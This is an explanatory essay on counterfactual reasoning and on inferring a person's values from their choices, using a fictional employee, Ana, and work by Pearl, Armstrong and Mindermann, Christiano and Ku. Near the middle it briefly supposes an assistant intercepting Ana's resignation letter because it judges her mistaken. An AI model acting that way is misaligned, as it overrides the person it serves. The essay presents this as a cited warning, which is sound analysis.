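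Evidence narrows the range most when it places a person in a group whose behaviour in one of the moods is almost certain. Suppose that employees with an old resignation letter in their drafts resign with probability 0.95 when angry and 0.9 when calm. If Ana has such a letter, the probability that she would have resigned if calm is between 0.89 and 0.95. This would support her manager's view that she had been on her way out for a year. Suppose that employees with no such letter and a large mortgage resign with probability 0.3 when angry and 0.02 when calm. If Ana is one of them, that probability is below 0.07, and her friend is probably right.

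In a drug example from Mueller and colleagues, 68 per cent of the patients who chose to take the drug recovered, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But men took it more often than women and also recovered more often. Correcting for this with the records still leaves the possibility that up to 29.7 per cent of patients owe their recovery to the drug. Calculating the bounds separately for men and women lowers that maximum to about 1 per cent. Only one of the 110 women who took the drug recovered, and almost all the men recovered without it, so the drug could have helped very few people.

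Such a large improvement is unusual. In simulations with randomly generated probabilities, Mueller and colleagues found that using the causal diagram reduced the average width of the range from between 0.22 and 0.48, depending on the diagram, to about 0.17. A range of 17 percentage points would often still be too wide to settle a case like Ana's.

Experiments and ordinary records can be more informative together than apart. Suppose again that anger strikes three quarters of the impulsive people and one quarter of the cautious ones, so that half the staff are angry, but that nobody has recorded temperament. An experiment finds that 0.3 of the staff would resign if everyone were calm. Staff records show that 0.2 of the people who are calm anyway resign. Forney's notes explain how to combine the two:

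P(resign_calm | angry) = (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4.

The angry half of the staff would therefore resign more often than average even if they were calm. This calculation works only when there are two moods. It also uses only the fact that a person was angry, not yet that she resigned.

Tian and Pearl include both facts in an invented lawsuit about Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the drug seems almost harmless. Among patients who decided for themselves, half took the drug. Of those who took it, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who didn't. Since the people who avoided the drug were half of all patients, their deaths come to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, exactly the number expected if nobody took it. So nobody who chose the drug, including Mr A, would have died without it.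 Numbers rarely match this neatly in practice, but the same reasoning applies to Ana. If resignations among calm employees already equalled the total expected if everyone were calm, no angry employee would have resigned if calm.

An employer can't make people calm, but it could offer a random half of them a walk. Balke and Pearl show that such an experiment can sometimes be very informative, even though people may ignore the offer. In their fictional case, a company sends free samples of an antacid to random households. On average, taking it lowers the probability of an ulcer by 15 to 23 percentage points. But among people who received the sample, took it and developed an ulcer, at most 7 per cent would have had one if they had not taken it. The drug therefore caused nearly all the ulcers in this group, which gives these people a reason to sue even though the drug prevents more ulcers than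 it causes overall.

Knowing the steps between cause and effect can also narrow the range. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, a drug affects recovery only by changing whether a patient develops inflammation, which happens to 10 per cent of patients with or without the drug. The drug can therefore change the outcome for at most 20 per cent of patients, and it can help at most half of these. The upper limit on the share of patients who benefit falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Similarly, if anger causes resignations only by stopping people from talking to anyone first, and it rarely stops them, it can't explain many resignations. *Bounding Probabilities Of Causation Through The Causal Marginal Problem* adds that separate studies of different treatments can narrow the range when they measure the same outcome. A study of how pay rises affect resignations might therefore help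 even if it didn't measure anger.

The most direct evidence about Ana would be her own behaviour when calm. Suppose the overnight mail system asked 120 people who had resigned in anger whether they still wanted to. If 60 said yes, that would suggest "same ranking", while only 30 would suggest "reversed ranking". This works only if their background factors stay the same overnight. Tian and Pearl consider this a good approximation for a faulty machine or a patient's genes, but a poorer one for an economy, where outside events keep changing what people do. Ana's savings will probably be the same in the morning, but she may have slept badly or argued with her husband. The mail system would miss such changes because it would record only whether she still wanted to send the letter.

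## What should stay the same in the imagined situation?

When we calculated what Ana would have done, we made her calm and left the meeting unchanged. But people rarely stay calm when a manager blames them for someone else's mistake, so "if Ana had been calm" could also suggest that the meeting went better.

Calming her without changing the meeting is a *surgical intervention*. A *backtracking counterfactual* instead changes the earlier causes of her mood and leaves the causal laws intact.

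### Opposite answers from one diagram

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) uses a version of the firing squad example in which both riflemen do exactly as the captain signals. The court orders the execution, both riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Would he have died if the first rifleman had not shot? If we intervene only on the first rifleman, perhaps by jamming his rifle, the second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, the first rifleman can only have held his fire because the court gave no order, so nobody shoots and the prisoner lives.

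Ana's afternoon could have the same structure. Suppose the accusation makes her angry and also makes her distrust her manager, and that either is enough to make her resign:

| | Accused | Angry | Distrusts manager | Resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Surgical intervention | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Backtracking | no | no | no | no |

In any deterministic model, the laws and earlier events together produce Ana's anger, so she could have been calm only if the laws or those events had been different. Most philosophers have followed David Lewis, who allowed a "small miracle" that breaks the laws locally. Pearl's interventions similarly replace one equation. More recently, several philosophers have argued for changing the earlier events instead. Julian Reiss thinks historians already do this, because they consider only changes that were likely at the time.

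But backtracking can mislead us about causes. In an example used in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. If neither of them throws in the nearest situation where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause even though his rock hit nothing. Similarly, backtracking would lead us to blame Ana's anger for a resignation that her distrust alone would have produced.

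### How to calculate a backtracking counterfactual

Adapted to Ana, a numerical example from von Kügelgen and colleagues has three variables: the harshness of the meeting (X), her anger (Y) and her inclination to resign (Z). The equations are

X = U_X,  Y = X + U_Y,  Z = X + Y + U_Z,

where U_X, U_Y and U_Z are background factors. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors must be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if her anger had been only 1?

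A surgical intervention keeps X at 1 and sets Y to 1, so Z = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we backtrack, the equation for anger still holds, so X + U_Y must equal 1, which many combinations satisfy. If Ana was less irritable that day, U_Y falls to 0 and Z is again 1. If the meeting was milder, X falls to 0 and Z is 0. If each accounts for half of the change, Z is 0.5.

To choose among these possibilities, we need a *backtracking conditional*, written P_B(u* | u). It gives the probability of each set of imagined background factors u*, given the actual ones u. Usually it should favour imagined factors close to the actual ones. The calculation then has three steps:

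1. *Cross-world abduction*: infer the actual and imagined background factors together, using both what happened and what we are supposing.
2. *Marginalisation*: add up the probabilities over all possible actual factors, which leaves a distribution over the imagined ones.
3. *Prediction*: run the unchanged equations with the imagined factors.

Suppose the imagined factors follow normal distributions around the actual ones, with variances σ_X² for the meeting and σ_Y² for Ana's irritability. The average value of Z is then 1/(1 + r), where r = σ_X²/σ_Y². If the meeting and her irritability could equally easily have been different, r is 1 and the average is 0.5. If the meeting could hardly have gone differently, r is close to 0 and the average approaches 1, the surgical answer.

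We can't determine r from any record of Ana's afternoon. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat the backtracking conditional as a design choice that depends on context and background knowledge. But backtracking requires less knowledge of the causal structure. Two models with different arrows give the same backtracking answers if they produce the same outcomes for every set of background factors. So we can't use backtracking to find out whether Ana's anger caused her distrust or the other way round.

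Sometimes backtracking has no solution. If anger always matched the harshness of the meeting exactly, Ana could not be calm in a harsh one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest giving each variable a switch that can override its equation, and assigning a probability to the switch being used. We could then judge whether a polite manager or a sedative is the more likely explanation of her calm.

The word "calm" also doesn't specify exactly what Ana would feel. *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* points out that a supposition often doesn't specify a single intervention, especially when it negates one value of a variable that has more than two. If Ana had not been angry, she might have been serene, amused or hurt. The paper argues that we prefer the scenarios that are more likely given what we know about causes. After such a meeting, the most likely alternative to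 anger is probably hurt.

### The juror who must disregard a fact

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the example of a trial to distinguish four ways of supposing that something is false. RM is on trial for killing Tybalt. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a brawl with the Capulets, which would suggest that he has a bad character and is probably guilty. The judge tells the jurors to act as if RM had not been involved in the brawl.

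A juror using a "causal" counterfactual cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to false. But she still heard the journalist and the judge talk about it, so she has to explain why they would discuss something that never happened. She might infer a conspiracy to frame RM and conclude that he is innocent, which the judge clearly didn't intend.

An "evidential" counterfactual also sets the brawl to false but cuts no arrows, so the juror must also explain the brawl's causes. Suppose RM has the tattoo of the Montague gang, and every member took part in the brawl. The juror might have to imagine a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep to explain the tattoo.

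In the "closest world" approach, the juror also changes some of her observations. She imagines that there was no brawl, that nobody in court mentioned one and that RM has no tattoo. This seems closer to what the judge wanted, but it requires a measure of how far apart two worlds are.

Even this becomes difficult for a juror who is an old friend of RM and watched him plan the brawl for days, because she would have to deny much of her experience. Armstrong suggests that she use the "closest model" in which she is not an expert on RM, and reason as an ordinary juror would about an ordinary defendant. He thinks the right choice depends on the purpose of the supposition, which here is to give RM a fair trial.

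The conspiracy appears only because the juror treats what she heard as a fact about the imagined trial. A twin network would keep the journalist's remark on the actual side, where it is evidence about the background factors. On the imagined side there would be no brawl, so the journalist would not mention one. Likewise, if Ana's e-mail is full of capital letters, we can use that as evidence about her, but we should not have to explain why a calm Ana would write it.

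The closest model is less useful for Ana. Her husband may know her too well to imagine her calm after such an insult, but if he imagines an ordinary employee instead, he no longer uses what he knows about her, which was the reason for asking him.

### What people do when they imagine alternatives

People sometimes backtrack and sometimes don't. *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (Lucas and Kemp, 2015) extends Pearl's model to allow for both. In its *extended structural model*, each background factor keeps its actual value in the imagined situation with probability s, called *stability*. Otherwise, the model draws a new value from the factor's usual distribution.

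For example, someone cooks bacon, the smoke alarm goes off and the neighbours complain. People cook bacon with probability 0.9, and the air currents carry the smoke to the alarm with probability 0.9. Would there have been bacon if the alarm had been silent? With s at 0.5, the bacon and the air currents each stay as they were with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If somebody had disabled the alarm, the probability of bacon would therefore be 0.95. If we merely suppose that the alarm was silent, something must explain the silence, and the probability falls to

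(0.95 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.487.

Lucas and Kemp tested the model with stories about hormones in mice, a topic on which people have few prior beliefs. Of the 111 people who answered the counterfactual questions, 64 passed all the comprehension checks. In one story, hormone A causes B, B causes C, and a mouse has all three. Participants were more likely to think the mouse would still have had A if a special diet had prevented B than if they had observed that B was absent. They also considered situations that differed from the actual one more than necessary, as long as those situations were likely. The model fitted the answers best with a stability of 0.53.

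The order of questions matters too. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) found that people backtrack more when asked about the causes of an imagined change, while most don't when asked directly about its effects. *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 320 people in that study. Participants saw a device with four components arranged like the firing squad, and were asked what the other three would have done if one rifleman's component had been in the opposite state. Half were asked about the captain's component first, and half about the prisoner's.

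Navarre and colleagues compared models that backtrack with models that intervene surgically. In some versions, people tend to treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined situation. The researchers fitted each model to seven of the eight experimental groups and tested it on the remaining one. These are the average prediction errors, where lower is better and random guessing scores 83.2:

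| | Keeps earlier answers | Treats each question afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Surgical | 72.2 | 77.2 |

In the best model, people keep an earlier answer with probability 0.66. They always backtrack, but often only as far as an unseen cause close to the change, such as a rifleman ignoring the order. This looks like surgery because the captain's order stays in place. Someone who has just said that the prisoner would still have died has a reason to assume that the captain gave the order and therefore the rifleman disobeyed it. The explanation is plausible, but the model has ten adjustable numbers and the data are only 24 average answers.

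Ana's answer to whether she would have resigned may change if we first ask her what would have kept her calm. That question may lead her to imagine a better meeting, and she may still be imagining it when we ask about resigning.

People also differ in how much of the actual situation they keep. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, asked 47 students 56 questions each about four hormones. They compared the extended structural model with two models in which people start from the actual situation and imagine a limited number of random changes. The *exogenous sampler* changes the background factors, while the *counterfactual mutation sampler* changes the hormones. They also included a baseline model that did not use the actual situation.

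The extended structural model was best for about 40 per cent of the students, the exogenous sampler for 29 per cent, the baseline for 21 per cent and the mutation sampler for 10 per cent. For the counterfactual questions, the two leading models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average answers, but only 0.64 with individual students' answers. The study can't show when people prefer surgery, because its questions were only about what would have been true if a hormone "had been observed" to be different.

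Ana's friend and her manager could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what Ana would have done if she had been calm, because one of them keeps more of that afternoon the same. These experiments can help us work out which version each of them has in mind, but they don't tell us which version to use for a considered choice.

### When anger is also a reason

Surgery fits the terms Ana might set, which are to keep her history as it was and lower only her anger. The accusation is part of that history. If we imagine a polite manager instead, we learn what might have kept her at the firm. That is useful to the manager, but it doesn't tell us what she would choose after being blamed.

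It is hard to decide what counts as Ana's anger. It includes a pounding heart and an urge to act at once, but also the judgment that her manager treated her unfairly, which may be correct. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it makes things worse for the angry person. If so, a version of Ana who feels nothing when blamed for a colleague's mistake may be missing something that the angry Ana saw.

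But anger can also distort judgment. In experiments published in 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that angry people judged risks more optimistically than fearful people did. If Ana is angry, she may underestimate how long she would be out of work. She could also recognise an injustice without being angry about it, as most of us do when we remember an old one.

Suppose that, after such an accusation, 60 per cent of employees resign if they are agitated and think the accusation unfair, 35 per cent if they think it unfair but are not agitated, and 5 per cent if neither applies. Removing only the agitation lowers the rate from 60 to 35 per cent. If the model has a single variable for anger that includes both the agitation and the judgment that the accusation is unfair, removing it lowers the rate to 5 per cent. A researcher could describe either result as what calm employees would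 do.

It therefore seems best to represent agitation and the judgment of unfairness separately, remove the agitation, and keep the judgment unless the facts contradict it. If Ana misheard and her manager was defending her, we should correct her belief whatever her mood, because it is false. If she was angry about a quarrel at breakfast, her anger is weak evidence about her manager, so we lose little by removing it.

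Feeling and judgment may be hard to separate in practice because of the hot-cold empathy gap. There is also little data, because few people stay calm through such a meeting, and some of those who do may not care about the job.

A night's delay helps with the data because it lets ordinary causes calm people down after the accusation has happened. But by morning Ana may have persuaded herself that the accusation was fair because she can't afford to leave. The mail system could therefore ask her both whether she still wants to send the letter and whether she still thinks her manager treated her unfairly. If she has dropped both the letter and the complaint without learning anything new, the delay may have led her to give up a good reason for leaving.

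## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

If we remove Ana's agitation but keep her sense of injustice, we treat the agitation as a distortion and the sense of injustice as part of what she cares about. Psychologists and AI researchers try to separate the two by modelling how beliefs, values, biases and chance combine to produce choices. They search for the combination that best explains what a person did, then correct the beliefs, remove the biases and recompute the choice.

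### From a choice to its causes

Suppose Ana weighs the relief of leaving against the cost of being out of work, which is 2 points a month, and staying is worth 0. Many models assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. Under the common *softmax* rule, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(α × value), where α measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large α she almost always picks the best option. For Ana's two options, this gives

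P(resign) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × value of leaving)).

If α is 0.5 and finding a new job really takes six months, two very different explanations fit her resignation equally well:

| | Too optimistic about jobs | Badly wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from leaving | 8 | 18 |
| Months she expects to be out of work | 1 | 6 |
| Value of leaving, as she sees it | 6 | 6 |
| Probability of resigning | 0.95 | 0.95 |
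| Value of leaving with the true figure | −4 | 6 |
| Probability of resigning with the true figure | 0.12 | 0.95 |

We could separate Ana's values from her mistakes by asking her how long she expected to be out of work. Her resignation alone isn't enough, because a weaker desire combined with a false belief could have led to the same choice. The calculation also redraws the chance part of her decision, as the "fresh chance" model of her firm did.

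### Inferring goals from movements

People work backwards from actions to goals all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled how they do it. An observer assumes that others take fairly efficient routes to their goals, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked places each dot was heading for. The researchers described the dots as intelligent aliens. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a shortcut to goal B. When a dot went around the wall instead, people thought B less likely, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. For example, suppose dots heading for B take the long way round in 1 case in 10, and dots heading for A do so in 6 cases in 10.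 If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of B falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14.

The best model allowed a dot's goal to change along the way, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings. A simple rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96, because most paths made the goal easy to infer. The difference was larger when people judged afterwards what a dot's goal had been earlier (0.95 against 0.91). In the last experiment, 23 people saw dots make detours and predicted their routes from new starting points. The predictions of a model that allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal correlated at 0.96 with their answers.

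These are impressive results about how people infer others' goals, but the researchers drew the paths, so the aliens had no actual goals against which to check people's inferences. The models also assumed that the aliens knew their surroundings perfectly, and under that assumption someone who walks to a closed shop appears to want to visit a closed shop.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also accounts for false beliefs and temptation. Its example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and Stuhlmüller later led the study of quick and slow judgments.

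The model describes a person by their beliefs, how much they value each outcome, how strongly they discount the future, how random their choices are, and whether they foresee their own impatience (*sophisticated*) or not (*naive*). The program tests many combinations of these five properties and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given what the person did.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, where she gives in and eats a doughnut. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. The model can explain her route if she slightly prefers the café and is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she does foresee this, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts. But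 if Beth's route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been going there without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes in their own words, and people mentioned the same things. These people had no information about the person's past choices or knowledge, and they mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked those explanations higher. Another group of 120 people had already seen the person choose the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

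In the most striking test, someone ate doughnuts on two days and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A version of the model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54 per cent thought that the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split, but the result still suggests that many don't simply count choices. As in the maze study, the standard for judging the model was what observers believed, and the researchers called for better standards in future work.

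People also make bad plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planning a little, acting, then planning again. A program using this model can infer a person's goal even from a failed attempt to reach it.

### Is impatience a mistake?

Suppose that someone values money at

amount / (1 + days of delay).

She takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, because 15/2 is only 7.5. But she prefers 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten days, because 15/12 is 1.25 and 10/11 is about 0.91. If she can change her mind on the tenth day, she will take the 10. Psychologists call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting*.

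If the discounting is a bias, we remove it and compare 15 with 10, so her considered choice is to wait. If she really cares more about the present, there is nothing to correct, and her considered choice today is to take the 10. Both accounts use the same formula and predict the same choices, so we can't learn which is right by offering her more sums at more dates.

We could also remove only the inconsistency, so that she discounts every day at the same rate. She would then wait for the 15 in both cases, unless she discounted by more than a third per day. This is a milder correction than removing all impatience, but we would still be treating her reversal as a mistake.

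Her willingness to commit in advance doesn't settle the matter. If she foresees that she will take the 10 on the tenth day, she would now give up as much as 4.09 of the 15 to lock in the later payment, since 10.91 in eleven days is worth the same to her as 10 in ten days. But when the tenth day comes, she would pay up to 2.5 to break the lock. To tell which offer reflects her values, we need to know whether she judges better when the payments are further off, and the snack experiments in Amsterdam gave reasons to doubt that distance in time always improves judgment.

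### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem applies to much more than impatience. In the paper, a person's *policy* is what she would do in every possible situation. A *reward function* gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation, and a *planner* turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, haste and bias. To separate her values from her mistakes, we have to split her policy into a planner and a reward function.

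Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. Ana's resignation is therefore compatible with any values. An assistant trying to serve her values then has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, she might have values by which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

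Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They then show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The first three rows below are their examples of such explanations, applied to Ana:

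| What Ana wants | How she chooses | Her choice without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Acts the same way whatever she wants | No choice is better than another |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Resign |
| To avoid exactly what she does | Always picks the worst option | Stay |
| Fair treatment and a career | Sensibly, but hastily when angry | Perhaps stay |
| The reverse of fair treatment and a career | Works against her own aims, but hastily when angry | Perhaps resign |

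These explanations are simple because a few lines of code can turn a description of Ana's behaviour into any of the first three. Every explanation that fits also has to contain enough information to produce that behaviour. So if K is the complexity and c is the length of the extra code,

K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(simplest explanation that fits) + c.

The last row reverses both the values and the planner of the row above. The two reversals cancel out, so Ana's behaviour stays the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of Ana's values from its opposite. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be that people are fully rational and every decision they make is the best they could have made.

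Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias must include a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is plausible but not certain, since the shortest program for everything Ana does might represent her real values and her real haste. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity would still not single it out, because its reverse would do equally well.

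Including the program's running time in the measure of complexity does not solve the problem either. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude the first three rows, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that someone could build other absurd explanations that split the complexity more evenly.

### The "easy" goal inference problem

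Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without proving a theorem. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants. He thought researchers had made very little progress on this problem in general.

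Christiano's reason is that predictive accuracy is the wrong standard for a model of behaviour, because a perfect prediction of what Ana does includes all her mistakes. To do better than Ana, an AI system needs a model of her errors that specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". He doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. No amount of training on behaviour will produce it either, because the data don't label the mistakes. Simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

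Because some background factors were unmeasured, the causal models of Ana's firm could not show what she would have done if calm. Christiano's table would contain that information, as would the policy that Armstrong and Mindermann assume we know. One entry in the table would describe the accusation followed by a quiet night at home, and would show whether she sends the letter. So if we define her considered choice by conditions she could actually be in, we can avoid the problem of separating her values from her mistakes.

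But if Ana has a tendency in every situation, such as impatience, no entry shows her without it. We would also have to decide which entries count as reflection, since the table would include nights when a persuasive friend comes to dinner. Nobody has the complete table, and researchers model values and biases partly to fill in the missing entries.

### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One example would be that people don't systematically choose whatever they like least.

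The café model makes many such assumptions. It assumes that people pursue what they value, with some randomness, and that they may have false beliefs or discount hyperbolically. This excludes the absurd explanations, so the model can reach sensible conclusions. But if a person makes a kind of mistake that the model leaves out, the model may treat that mistake as a value. For example, it has no variable for anger, so it might explain Ana's resignation by a strong wish to leave.

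Methods for inferring a person's reward function from behaviour, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, usually assume that the person already acts almost optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead consider someone who starts out making poor choices and learns to make better ones. In one version, the learner has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, her choices gradually approach a softmax rule based on the best strategy. For each version, they prove either that certain methods of inferring her preferences have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible.

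For things people do often, this assumption is more realistic than near-perfect choice. Someone who has bought lunch near her office for a year has had time to find out which café she likes, so her recent choices should be better evidence of her preferences than her first ones. The assumption seems less helpful for Ana, who has little experience of resigning. Some biases may also persist despite experience. If a person is still impatient after 20 years, a method that infers her values from her settled behaviour will presumably count impatience as one of them.

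### Asking the person

Treating what people say as evidence of their values is also a normative assumption. This applies to the smoker who says they want to quit, and to Ana if she says that she never wants to make a big decision while angry. What people say is part of their behaviour, so the absurd explanations can account for it too. For example, someone who always acts against her own aims would also misreport them.

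Armstrong and Mindermann object to this very reasonable assumption because people's assessments of their own rationality are unstable. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one side. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values, and most of us fail to notice some of our own biases.

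This is a good reason not to expect one exact account of a person's values, but her answers can still be useful. We can ask the impatient chooser about her impatience when both payments are far away, and again when she could have the 10 immediately. If she calls it a mistake both times, we have a good reason to correct it. If she calls it a mistake only when the money is far away, we should probably report both answers. The economists who showed people where their choices broke rules they had endorsed used a similar test.

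A person's agreement also affects what others may do with the estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. An assistant that concluded Ana had resigned by mistake would have a reason to intercept her resignation letter. But if she had told it beforehand to hold anything she wrote in anger, it would be following her instructions by holding the letter.

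### Evidence about how she decided

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that how someone reaches a decision can reveal what they want when the decision does not. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings and tens. She can lose only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds she worked out from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a lot, and think he has the tens because he seems confident.

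If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's behaviour, we would infer that she wanted the money. For Ana, it would help to know whether she looked at her savings before writing the e-mail or typed it in two minutes without looking at anything else.

We still have to interpret this evidence. A poker program might have a variable called "probability of winning", but brain cells have no such labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect model of a brain might not help without a way to translate its states into beliefs, preferences and biases.

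### Computing values from a model of the brain

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI, published as computer code in 2019, tries to define such a translation. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the project, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model, in Pearl's sense, of the world and the human brains in it.

The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain carries out. This algorithm consists of beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them, together with a translation from brain states into these terms. To pass, translating the brain's starting state and then running the algorithm must give the same decision as letting the brain run and then translating what it did. Among the algorithms that pass, Ku prefers those that summarise the brain's workings briefly and explain as much of them as possible. Ku also prefers those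 that make the person's beliefs coherent and her actions effective, which philosophers call *charity*.

The algorithm also includes higher-order preferences, which are a person's standards for what to value and how to decide. A person's rational values are those she would reach by following these standards better, without unrelated influences. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program simulates every way in which her brain could continue from its present state and combines the values that result. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, satisfies her standards and leaves her recognisably the same person. If one of Ana's standards is never to make a decision just to hurt someone, a continuation in which she gives up her resentment for this reason would count for more than one in which a drug takes it away.

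Ku's proposal requires an explanation to match the brain's causal workings as well as the person's behaviour. Charity makes it hard to explain Ana as someone who always works against her own aims. But it would also favour the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, and the match with her brain and the preference for brevity would have to rule that out. Nobody can test whether they would do so, because no computer could run the program on a real brain. Charity is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a more general one than a list of human biases.

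In a discussion of the proposal, one commenter asked how the program would recognise a distortion, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. By this test, Ana's impatience is a bias if her standards reject it, but it might be a taste in someone whose standards do not. This seems the right kind of answer, but people may have few clear standards about things like impatience, and their standards may conflict.

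Another commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* asked for whom a decision algorithm would be the better explanation. A being that knew every particle in Ana's brain could predict her without referring to beliefs or desires. The commenter would want such a being to model people by those people's own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. Ku thinks physical states count as beliefs and desires if they play the right role in the brain, regardless of who is observing them, but someone still has to specify that role.

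Ku contrasts the proposal with simulating a whole person who thinks for a long time, because that person's biases would affect the result. Ku gives a person's ordinary desires little weight unless the standards she uses when reflecting support them. The proposal therefore comes closer to estimating what Ana ought to want than what she would choose. To predict what she would do with the letter after a night's thought, we would have to add back her pride, her worry about the rent and every other influence that would remain after that night.

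## Can generative networks produce counterfactuals?

To predict what Ana would do if she still had her pride and her worry about the rent, a causal model needs equations for how such feelings affect her. A short table of probabilities was enough to begin with for her invented firm, but nobody could write one for how a face changes with age or how the wording of a letter depends on the writer's mood. Neural networks can learn relationships this complicated from examples, so researchers have tried using them in place of the equations.

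### Encode, change, decode

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, replace each equation with a network and keep Pearl's three steps: they encode the observed case into background factors, change one variable and decode the result. In symbols, a network learns

x = f(ε; pa),

where x is a variable, pa its direct causes and ε its background factors. If the function can run backwards, encoding is exact: ε = f⁻¹(x; pa).

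They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, which they had altered by computer so that thicker digits were also brighter. Since they had written the rule themselves, they knew what each digit would have looked like with a different thickness. Their rule for brightness was

brightness = 64 + 191 × σ(0.5ε + 2 × thickness − 5),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a digit has thickness 2.5 and brightness 183. Solving for ε gives 1, which means that the digit is brighter than most digits of its thickness. If its thickness had been 1.5, its brightness would have been 99. A typical digit of that thickness has a brightness of 87, so this digit would still have been unusually bright.

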